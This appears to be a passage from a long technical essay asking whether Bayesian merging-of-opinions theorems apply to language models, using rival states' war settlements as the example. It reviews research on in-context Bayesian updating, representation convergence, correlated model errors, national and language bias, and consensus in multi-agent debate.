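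The agents must also share the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can differ in how they resolve ties and programs that never finish. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. It describes rivals poorly, and a universal prior should have made shared assumptions of this kind unnecessary.

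### Agents that also predict themselves

The players so far have treated their own strategy as known and separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that also predict their own future actions. Each of an agent's hypotheses is a *universe* that describes both the agent and its surroundings. An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what a similar agent will choose, such as another copy of the same AI model.

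An agent's best response can change if it believes that another agent's choice is correlated with its own. Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. An agent believes that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability q. It expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 5/7. A standard player, who treats the other's choice as independent of its own, would defect.

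Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium* if they have a grain of truth. In this equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how similar the agents are. They use reflective oracles to construct agents with universal priors that meet the grain-of-truth condition. These priors give more weight to universes in which the agents resemble each other, because a single program for both agents has a shorter description than two unrelated programs.

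The equilibrium is subjective because the agents may never test some of their beliefs. An agent with q = 0.9 that always cooperates never sees how the other would respond to a defection. Its forecasts of actual play can be perfect even if q is far too high.

### Attacks that never happen

The same limitation matters for deterrence. Suppose that every year B could try to seize a border province from A. B would gain 1 if A gave way and lose 1 if A fought back, and B thinks A would fight with probability 0.9. The expected result of an attack is −0.8, so B leaves the province alone. In fact, A would give way. Both sides correctly forecast peace every year, so their forecasts of play agree completely, but B never discovers its mistake.

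Estimates of who would win a war are also beliefs of this kind. Suppose two sides' estimated chances of winning add up to 1.3. If fighting would have combined costs of 0.4, they can settle, and if nothing else bears on who would win, their estimates will still add up to 1.3 after a century of correctly predicted peace. If new weapons then cut the combined costs to 0.25, no split is acceptable to both, and their disagreement leads to war. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied throughout that century, but it did not guarantee that the two sides would come to agree on who would win.

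The results on reflective oracles have the same gap. Leike and colleagues show that if every player knows the others' strategies, there is an equilibrium in which everyone would also respond optimally after moves that no one makes. Players who have to learn generally don't reach such an equilibrium, because they see no evidence about the histories they avoid. Leike and colleagues regard this as unavoidable when the environment is unknown.

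Exploration would supply the missing evidence, but it could also get B destroyed. If B used Thompson sampling, it would act about one time in ten on the hypothesis that A gives way, so it would soon attack. If A fought back and destroyed B, the convergence theorem would still hold, because B would then receive the same reward whatever it did, and every strategy would count as a best response.

Rivals can get some evidence about unplayed moves without going to war. They can watch how the other side responds to smaller provocations or, if they are programs, let each other run copies of them under simulated attack. B must then judge whether A would behave the same way in a real war, and A has an incentive to make its copy look more willing to fight than A really is.

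## Whether trained models meet the theorems' conditions

The agents in the theorems have a prior and a rule for revising it, but a language model has no explicit version of either. It is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Developers train it by adjusting its numerical weights so that it assigns higher probability to the text in a large corpus. The merging argument can apply in two settings.

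During training, the evidence is the corpus. The prior is whatever determines what the network would learn from a given corpus, such as its architecture, random initial weights and training algorithm. Each model has its own corpus, so premise 2 fails.

A trained model's weights stay fixed during use. Its prior is the distribution over texts that training produced. Its evidence is the *context* (the instructions, documents and conversation in its input), and updating is the change in its probabilities as the context grows. Two models can have exactly the same context.

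*Everything Is Prediction* describes how these settings are connected. Suppose each text in the corpus comes from some hidden "concept" z, such as a topic or a task. An ideal predictor of the corpus gives the next token the probability

Σ P(next token | z) P(z | text so far),

where the sum is over all concepts. Before any text, the weight on each concept is its share of the corpus. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* similarly explains learning from examples in the context as a result of predicting the whole training mixture as well as possible. The evidence from training thus becomes the prior in use.

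In one sense, a frozen model satisfies premise 1 automatically. Multiplying its next-token probabilities along a text gives a joint probability for the text, and its later forecasts are by definition conditional probabilities of that joint distribution. But rivals need to agree about a proposition, such as A's victory, and people usually learn a model's opinion by adding a question to the context. The model's answers before and after some evidence need not follow Bayes' rule for any sensible set of hypotheses.

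### Tests with coins

In 2021 Xie and colleagues proposed that a model learning from examples in its context is implicitly doing Bayesian inference about a hidden concept. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of this idea. If the order of coin tosses doesn't matter, a Bayesian must give the same forecast for the next toss as for any later one. They gave models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 the results of 50 tosses, had them generate more, and compared their output with that of a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

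Most models passed over 25 further tosses, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent over 100 further tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed a test with normally distributed numbers.

Falck and colleagues concluded that this kind of learning isn't Bayesian, but the property they tested follows from Bayes' rule only if the agent believes that the order of the observations doesn't matter. An agent who expected streaks to end could fail the test while conditioning perfectly. The failures may therefore reflect a strange prior about coins, which would threaten premise 3 more than premise 1.

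*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) also attributes models' errors more to their priors than to their updating. All the models tested favoured heads before seeing any tosses. Models without instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests) generally gave heads a probability of 0.6 to 0.8 even when the prompt specified a different bias. Showing them tosses corrected this more effectively than stating the bias. The models' forecasts resembled those of a Bayesian who multiplies the weight of all earlier tosses by a factor γ at each new toss. In ordinary conditioning, γ is 1, but the best fits for eight models ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

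If these fits were exact, two models could disagree sharply about the same tosses. After a long run of tails and then two heads, the model with the lowest γ would give heads a probability of 0.90, and the model with the highest would give it 0.17. If a war depended on the next toss, and the model that gave 0.90 represented the side that wins on heads, both sides would expect to win and no settlement would be possible. More tosses would not end the disagreement, because both models keep discounting old evidence. But the coin in the experiment changed from 75 to 25 per cent heads halfway through, so some discounting was reasonable.

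In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used coins with fixed biases. They showed seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), 100 tosses one at a time. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives heads on the next toss a probability of 76/102, or about 0.75. The smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. Greater capability therefore didn't reliably bring the models closer to Bayes' rule.

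Some smaller models also gave visibly different forecasts when the same tosses arrived in a single message. Premise 2 may therefore require two models to receive their evidence in the same format.

In another task, the models inferred from film ratings which of four types of viewer had given them, then predicted how that viewer would rate another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Similarly, two models could agree about the state of two armies and still disagree about who would win.

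### Teaching models to update

Models can learn to update their beliefs better. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) simulated 624 travellers with different hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the traveller preferred.

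Most untuned models hardly improved after the first round, and extending the task to 30 rounds did not help much. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untuned models often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three models further, either on the travellers' real choices or on the guesses of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds. Random guessing would score 33 per cent, and the Bayesian program scored 81.

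| Model | No further training | Trained on real choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |

The Bayesian guesses were better training material even though many were wrong, and the improvement carried over to choosing hotels and shopping online.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the Gemma models more closely in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026). The model trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the program 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the model trained on real choices. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either. They also estimated each model's beliefs about the traveller from its internal activations, and found that the model trained on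 real choices had information that it didn't use in its recommendations.

Two models that each match the program in 84 per cent of cases could still differ from each other in up to 32 per cent. This kind of training also requires tasks for which someone can calculate the Bayesian answer, and nobody can do that for a war between new kinds of rivals.

### When reasoning reinforces the starting opinion

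Most capable models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's initial opinion predicts how that opinion will change during the reasoning. The tests used forecasting questions, contested value judgments and decisions about whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model estimated the first model's degree of belief from its text. The *Martingale Score* is the slope of the change in belief plotted against the starting belief. Whatever its starting belief, a Bayesian expects no change on average by its own probabilities, so the slope should be 0.

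He et al. found that reasoning tended to move beliefs further in the direction they already leaned, across many models and kinds of question. Suppose the change in belief is the same linear function of the starting belief for two models, with a slope of 0.1. Reasoning then multiplies the average gap between them by 1.1. A gap of 0.38, which allows a settlement, would grow to about 0.42, which is too large for one.

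A positive slope doesn't prove a violation of Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to events that happen nine times in ten and 0.4 to events that happen one time in ten. Good evidence should raise the first probability and lower the second on average, because both started too close to 0.5. But these updates would make the model more accurate, whereas He and colleagues found that higher scores went with lower accuracy on questions with known answers. Their explanation, that the models entrench their existing opinions, therefore seems more likely.

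Most of the models in these experiments are small, and none is among the most capable systems of late 2026. But the experiments show that a model's good performance on other tasks isn't enough reason to assume that premise 1 holds for it.

### Every text is possible, but the models are distinguishable

Premise 3 can be checked more directly. A language model's last step is a *softmax*, which converts the network's score s for each token into a probability by dividing e^s by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. Since e^s is never 0, every token has positive probability, and so does every finite text. Two models with the same vocabulary therefore satisfy local absolute continuity in both directions. (Some methods of generating text discard improbable tokens, which can break this condition.)

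Full absolute continuity is harder to meet. Suppose the Hellinger affinity between two models' next-token distributions is at most 0.99, whatever text has come before. Their affinity over two tokens is a sum over the possible first tokens. Each term is the square root of the product of the two models' probabilities for that first token, multiplied by the affinity between their distributions for the second token. The square roots add up to at most 0.99, and each is multiplied by an affinity of at most 0.99, so the total is at most 0.99².

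Each further token multiplies the affinity by at most 0.99, so over 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, the affinity is at most 0.99^1000, about 0.00004. Suppose a judge attributes a text of that length to whichever model gave it the higher probability. The probability that the judge misattributes a text from the first model, plus the probability that the judge misattributes one from the second, is then at most about 0.00004.

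The affinity over an infinite text is 0, so the models are mutually singular, as in the second case of Kakutani's dichotomy. The value of d_n stays at 1 however much text they share.

A frozen model can use only a fixed number of recent tokens, so it has finitely many possible full contexts. If it generated text forever, each of these contexts would recur infinitely often, because every token always has positive probability. If two models with the same context length give different forecasts in even one full context, that difference, however small it is, recurs forever without shrinking, and the models are mutually singular. Premise 3 therefore fails for any two frozen models unless their forecasts are identical in every full context.

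These differences may not matter in practice. If the affinity for the next token is 0.99, the total variation distance is at most √(1 − 0.99²), or about 0.14. For example, one model might give "yes" a probability of 0.50 and the other 0.64. If "yes" means that A will win, the models can still settle, because the gap is well below 0.4. The table gives the possible distances when the affinity is exactly 0.99 at every token.

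| Tokens ahead | Affinity | Least possible distance | Greatest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.99996 | 1 |

Two models are guaranteed to be able to settle a dispute only if the disputed answer depends on no more than eight tokens. If each model first writes 100 tokens of reasoning, small differences along the way could in the worst case lead to very different conclusions, though two models can also word their reasoning differently and still reach the same answer.

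Vovk's betting formula applies to such models because a softmax never assigns any token a probability of 0. Suppose two models forecast the same 1,000-token text from the outside world, and their forecasts have an affinity of 0.99 at every token. The two sceptics can bet so that the product of their fortunes exceeds 500 million. At least one sceptic must then have multiplied its money by more than 23,000, so at least one model has a poor record on that text.

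### Different corpora

Developers draw on many of the same public sources, such as web pages, encyclopedias and computer code, but most don't publish their full corpora, so outsiders can't measure the overlap. Overlap is also a poor guide to whether models will agree. Two models trained on separate random halves of the same very large collection would learn nearly the same distribution, despite sharing no documents. Models that share most of their documents can still differ because of the ones they don't share.

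Differences in the proportions of two models' training texts can stop mattering once the models are given the same context. Suppose A is predicted to win 80 per cent of the time in texts of kind X and 20 per cent of the time in texts of kind Y. X makes up 90 per cent of one model's corpus and 10 per cent of the other's, and Y makes up the rest. Without any context, ideal predictors of the two corpora give a prediction that A will win probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26, which are too far apart for a settlement. If both then receive a document that is 100 times as probable under X as under Y, their probabilities become 0.80 and 0.75.

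This works only if both corpora contain enough of X. If one developer's filter removed all of it, that model would still give every X text a positive probability, but nothing in its training would lead it to continue one correctly. Even when the models agree, they agree on the forecast such a text would contain, which may not be A's real chance of winning. If X is one side's newspapers, both models may have learned to reproduce the same slant.

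The language and date of the training text can have more lasting effects. Two models that learn about a rivalry mainly from text in different countries' languages may be trained on different accounts of it. A model whose corpus ends before a new weapon appears can't learn about that weapon from more text from before then.

*Post-training*, the stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant, can change how a model responds to later evidence. In Gupta and colleagues' coin experiment, γ was 0.88 for the original Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for the instruction-tuned version, while for Mistral 7B it rose from 0.69 to 0.91. Two models first trained on the same text can therefore come to weigh shared evidence quite differently.

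### What more data can't settle

If two models were trained on the same corpus, enlarging it would usually reduce the effects of their architectures and random initial weights. Suppose each model's average log loss is within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible. The inequality between KL divergence and total variation from the section on speed then implies that each model's forecasts are, on average, within 0.1 of the ideal ones in total variation. The two models' forecasts are therefore within 0.2 of each other on average, however different their architectures.

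This average covers only text like that in the corpus. Training is *underspecified* when models that fit the available data equally well behave differently on new inputs. Suppose that in every war the corpus describes, the larger army also had the better weapons. One model may learn to predict victory from size and another from weapons. Both will predict the recorded wars equally well, and more records of the same kind won't distinguish them. But if a larger army faces a better-armed one, the models may assign high probability to different winners. The rule a model learns could depend on its architecture or even its random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

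Gupta and colleagues compared models in the Pythia family, which share their training data but range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Size made little difference to the models' initial expectations about coins or to how much they gained from examples. This is one simple task, but it suggests that models trained on the same data can have similar priors even when they differ greatly in size.

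Qiu and colleagues repeated their training on the flight task three times with different random seeds. Results varied less after training on Bayesian guesses than after training on real choices, so better training data can make the outcome depend less on the random seed.

The same experiment shows how far a model can remain from its theoretical limit. With unlimited data, an ideal learner trained on travellers' real choices would also come to forecast those choices as a Bayesian would, because Bayesian forecasts have the lowest expected log loss. But Qiu and colleagues' training set had ten interactions per traveller, and the two kinds of training produced clearly different models from the same starting point.

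### Retrieval, web access and continued learning

Developers can restore some of the premises by changing what a model can access. *Retrieval* software finds documents and adds them to a model's context. Giving two models the same documents restores the shared evidence that premise 2 requires. Recent documents can also make up for training corpora that end on different dates. But the weights stay the same, so the result depends on how well each model updates from its context.

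Web access makes more evidence available, which helps with premise 5, but it doesn't ensure that models see the same evidence. Each model chooses its own searches, and one that is confident of winning may never look for signs of weakness. A rival can also publish misleading pages. Two models could exchange records of everything they have read, but each would need a way to check that the other had left nothing out.

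Continued learning changes a model's weights as new evidence arrives. The model then isn't limited to a fixed number of recent tokens, so its differences from another model can keep shrinking. It can also learn about possibilities that its original corpus didn't contain, which helps with premise 4. If both models learn from the same stream, premise 2 holds for the new evidence. Full merging would still require the differences to shrink fast enough for the sum of the terms 1 − ρ_n to be finite. Ordinary training updates don't guarantee this because they aren't exact conditioning.

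Two competing developers would probably each train their models on data from their own users. Continued learning could then move the models' beliefs further apart.

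## Measured agreement between models trained on different data

Two models can agree even when they don't meet the theorems' conditions, so it matters how much they agree in practice. Researchers have compared models' internal representations, answers and errors, and stated probabilities. Only the probabilities bear directly on merging or on whether two sides can settle, but much of the published evidence is about representations and answers.

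### Internal representations

A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers called a *representation*. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from.

The numbers in different models' representations aren't directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each model represents as similar. For each item in a collection, they found its k nearest neighbours in each model. The alignment score is the average share of these neighbours that two models have in common. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

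Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more aligned with one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models were more aligned with vision models, but the alignment score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

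A model trained only on pictures and a model trained only on text have no documents in common, so overlapping data can't easily explain a similarity between them. Huh and colleagues attribute it mainly to the world that both kinds of data describe. They argue that few representations work well for many tasks, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also prove that certain learners converge in an idealized world where pictures and text each preserve all the information about every event, though real captions leave out most of a picture. They add that researchers' shared habits and hardware may also push models towards the same design.

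In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that bigger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. Wider networks represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which produces more chance similarity, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its alignment with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that uses the whole pattern of similarities, but left it near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They concluded that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart items are.

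In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. Recent language models also didn't continue the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. But language models remained very similar to one another. When six read descriptions of pictures from the same category, their rankings of which descriptions were most alike correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. All six had learned from text, probably much of it the same, so this result can't show whether the similarity comes from shared data or from shared contact with the world.

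*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models share relations between items rather than distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the studies disagree partly because some use stricter tests than others. Comparing an item's ten nearest neighbours among millions of items is a much stricter test than comparing ten among a thousand, which explains at least part of the fall in agreement that Koepke and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues also found that the trend remained after the shuffling correction when they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching pair. They leave open whether whole representations converge.

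Even perfectly aligned representations would not guarantee similar probabilities. Suppose two models each represent a possible war by a single number, and both use the same number for each war. The war between A and B is 2. One model's last layer converts 2 into a probability of 0.88 that A wins, and the other's converts it into 0.12. The distances between wars are the same in both models, so their alignment score is 1, but their forecasts are 0.76 apart. Aligned representations suggest that two models draw the same distinctions, which may help them consider the same hypotheses, but they don't determine the probabilities either model assigns to those hypotheses.

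### Shared errors

Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right, so researchers examine agreement when models are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
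| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but accuracy mattered more. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that the rate of shared errors rises by about 2 percentage points when two models come from the same company, and by about 13 points when both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

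The random baseline makes these figures look more striking than they are. Suppose a question has three wrong options, one of which attracts 70 per cent of all wrong answers while the others attract 15 per cent each. When two models both answer wrongly, they will give the same wrong answer 53.5 per cent of the time even if their errors are independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether agreement counts as excessive depends on the choice of baseline, models and questions.

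Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used the models' probabilities as well as their answers. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

where observed agreement is the probability that answers drawn from the two models' stated probabilities coincide. If two models give the right one of four options an average probability of 0.7, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a CAPA of 0.25. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more capable models were more similar. But CAPA also assumes that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so tempting options can raise it too.

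Newer results support the same conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. On one benchmark, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.42 for pairs of leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a weaker one with public weights. Adjusting for how hard the weaker judges found each item made almost no difference. The experiment does not identify the cause. Similar training could produce this pattern, but so could mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, because capable judges that gave the same correct answer would both be marked wrong.

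*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Their errors correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme items. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing those items changed the models' average errors by about 5 per cent. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others, so shared architecture is unlikely to be the main cause of the correlation. Similar training text and features of the questions both remain possible causes.

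Some of the agreement is on false answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right.

A shared error can help rivals avoid war as well as the truth can, because rivals whose models are wrong in the same way about who would win can still find a way to divide what they are disputing that both prefer to fighting.

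### Similar responses to open-ended requests

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that models also give similar responses to requests that have no right answer. In its best-known example, models' responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these responses with several methods and found that none supported the two clusters. They also objected to the baseline, the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer to some other request. Some excess similarity remained under a more demanding comparison, and they don't claim to have settled whether the effect is real.

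*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a 2026 experiment on 12 topics in which different models gave the same answer much more often than human participants, who did so 14 per cent of the time. This may help rivals for a reason unrelated to their beliefs. When many splits are better than war, two agents still have to settle on one, and they are more likely to do so if the same split seems obvious to both.

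### Country and language

One would expect rivals' models to differ most on political and historical questions. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had models describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and concluded that a model's stance appears to reflect its creators' worldview. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models neutral descriptions of historical events along with rival American, British, Soviet and Chinese accounts. The models favoured particular national accounts, and instructing them to be unbiased had little effect.

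One model can also give different answers in different languages. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that answers were nearly the same in all languages on settled matters such as Ottoman rule and the Holocaust in Romania. But on a statement about the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, answers in Russian matched the overall consensus only 15 per cent of the time.

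*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) separates the effect of language from the effect of a model's origin. The table gives the percentage of responses that an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, classified as framed in line with the Chinese state's position.

| Models | Questions in English | Questions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| From China | 7.1 | 18.7 |
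| From elsewhere | 1.6 | 6.4 |

A Chinese model questioned in English was about as likely to give such a response as a foreign model questioned in Chinese, so changing the language made about as much difference as changing the country of origin. Two rivals could therefore remove only part of the gap by asking the same question in the same language.

The remaining difference between models may come less from the training corpus than from post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, compared seven models before and after post-training, using forced choices about 28 pairs of countries. Post-training shifted six of the seven towards the developer's own country or region. The French model Mistral favoured France only when the questions were in French. Models without post-training often answer such questions erratically, which could hide an existing bias, but the result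 is still evidence against assuming that a common corpus would be enough to make models agree.

Differences between models from different countries are also limited. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys of moral and social values. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking the questions in Chinese changed this only slightly. Shared English-language text is a more plausible explanation than contact with the world, which can't explain the result because no fact about the world makes one population's values the correct survey answers.

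These studies measured descriptions, preferences and choices. A model can describe a country favorably without predicting that it will win a war, so the studies show where forecasts might differ but not by how much.

### Forecasts of the same events

Comparisons of forecasts come closer to what the theorems are about. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win in the same football matches. The average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943.

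A high correlation doesn't guarantee a small gap. If one model gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the correlation is perfect, but the models differ by 0.3 on two of the events. Another figure from the study, the improvement in *Brier score* from averaging the forecasts, does limit the gap. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a forecast and the result, so lower is better. The average forecast's score is lower than the individual forecasts' average score by exactly their mean squared distance from the average forecast. In this study, the improvement was only 0.0047.

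This implies that the typical (root-mean-square) total variation distance between two models' forecasts was at most about 0.09. A gap of 0.4, enough to rule out a settlement, therefore occurred in at most 5 per cent of comparisons.

The models' shared forecasts were also somewhat accurate. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, while a forecaster that gave each result a probability of one third would score 0.667. But football teams play often and leave long public records that all the models could learn from, whereas no such record exists for two countries that have never fought.

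*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers more varied events, with 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The study puts the typical figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3 and concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

That conclusion seems too strong if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Both forecasters' errors then include the same outcome, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of events that happen half the time. If their probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the models' forecasts are close, and a comparison with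 people would need the same questions and the same definition of error.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions on yes-or-no Metaculus questions. Many leading models made highly correlated predictions, but Grok 4's were less correlated with the others. The best combinations of forecasts drew on Grok 4 disproportionately, so its differences from the other models were useful and not just noise. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) similarly found that a program trained to combine 15 models' forecasts gave more weight to models whose errors were unlike the rest, while a model's own accuracy hardly affected its weight. Combining forecasts would help less if the models had already converged on the best available one.

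### Showing models the same evidence

The merging theorems predict how forecasts change as shared evidence accumulates. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models up to 16 pieces of evidence about scientific hypotheses with known answers. On average, the evidence moved the models towards the truth, but by very different amounts. It multiplied the odds on the right answer by about 2.7 for Qwen3 and 1.4 for Claude Opus 5.

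If both models had started at even odds, these factors would move one to 0.73 and the other to 0.58. Both would be nearer the truth, but they would differ by 0.15 after starting in agreement. Opus 5 may have moved less because it already knew more of the relevant science, or because it gave the evidence too little weight.

Models can also read the same document differently. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers score companies' earnings calls on 13 measures. If ambiguous calls caused the models to disagree, investors and financial analysts should also disagree more after those calls. The study found no such relationship, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from the models.

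### Showing models each other's answers

Models come to agree much more often when they see one another's opinions. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studied groups of three agents that debated questions. After twelve rounds, 94 to 99 per cent of the groups that had started divided were unanimous, compared with about 36 per cent when the agents only reflected on their own answers.

This agreement depended heavily on which answer the majority held at the start. Groups that began with a 2–1 split and became unanimous after three rounds of debate settled on the majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time, and often did so when it was wrong. Random copying among the agents would have produced the majority's answer about 67 per cent of the time, so the quality of the arguments may have mattered little.

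*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a Bayesian account of how debate could make agents agree without making them more accurate on average. Each agent treats the others' answers as observations and uses them to update a Dirichlet prior. The group's average probability of giving the right answer is then a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value. Three agents that start with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 may move closer together, but at the start of the debate the expected value of their final average is 0.5.

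People yield to a group less readily than language models do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) started each agent with the answer of a real participant in a group discussion. The human groups reached full consensus 24 per cent of the time, and the agent groups did so far more often. Accuracy also improved in more of the agent groups than the human groups, but the models could have solved the task without any discussion, so this doesn't show that they deliberated better.

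Deliberation seems more useful when agents have something different to contribute. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) had forecasters read two others' probabilities and reasons before revising their own. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), deliberation improves forecasts when the models differ but not when they are copies of one model. The survey also reports that agents given different evidence made more substantial revisions and herded less than agents all given the same evidence.

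Two rivals would have different evidence, but neither would have a majority to join. The agents in these debates also had nothing to lose by conceding, whereas a rival that accepts a lower estimate of its chances must then accept a smaller share of the prize.
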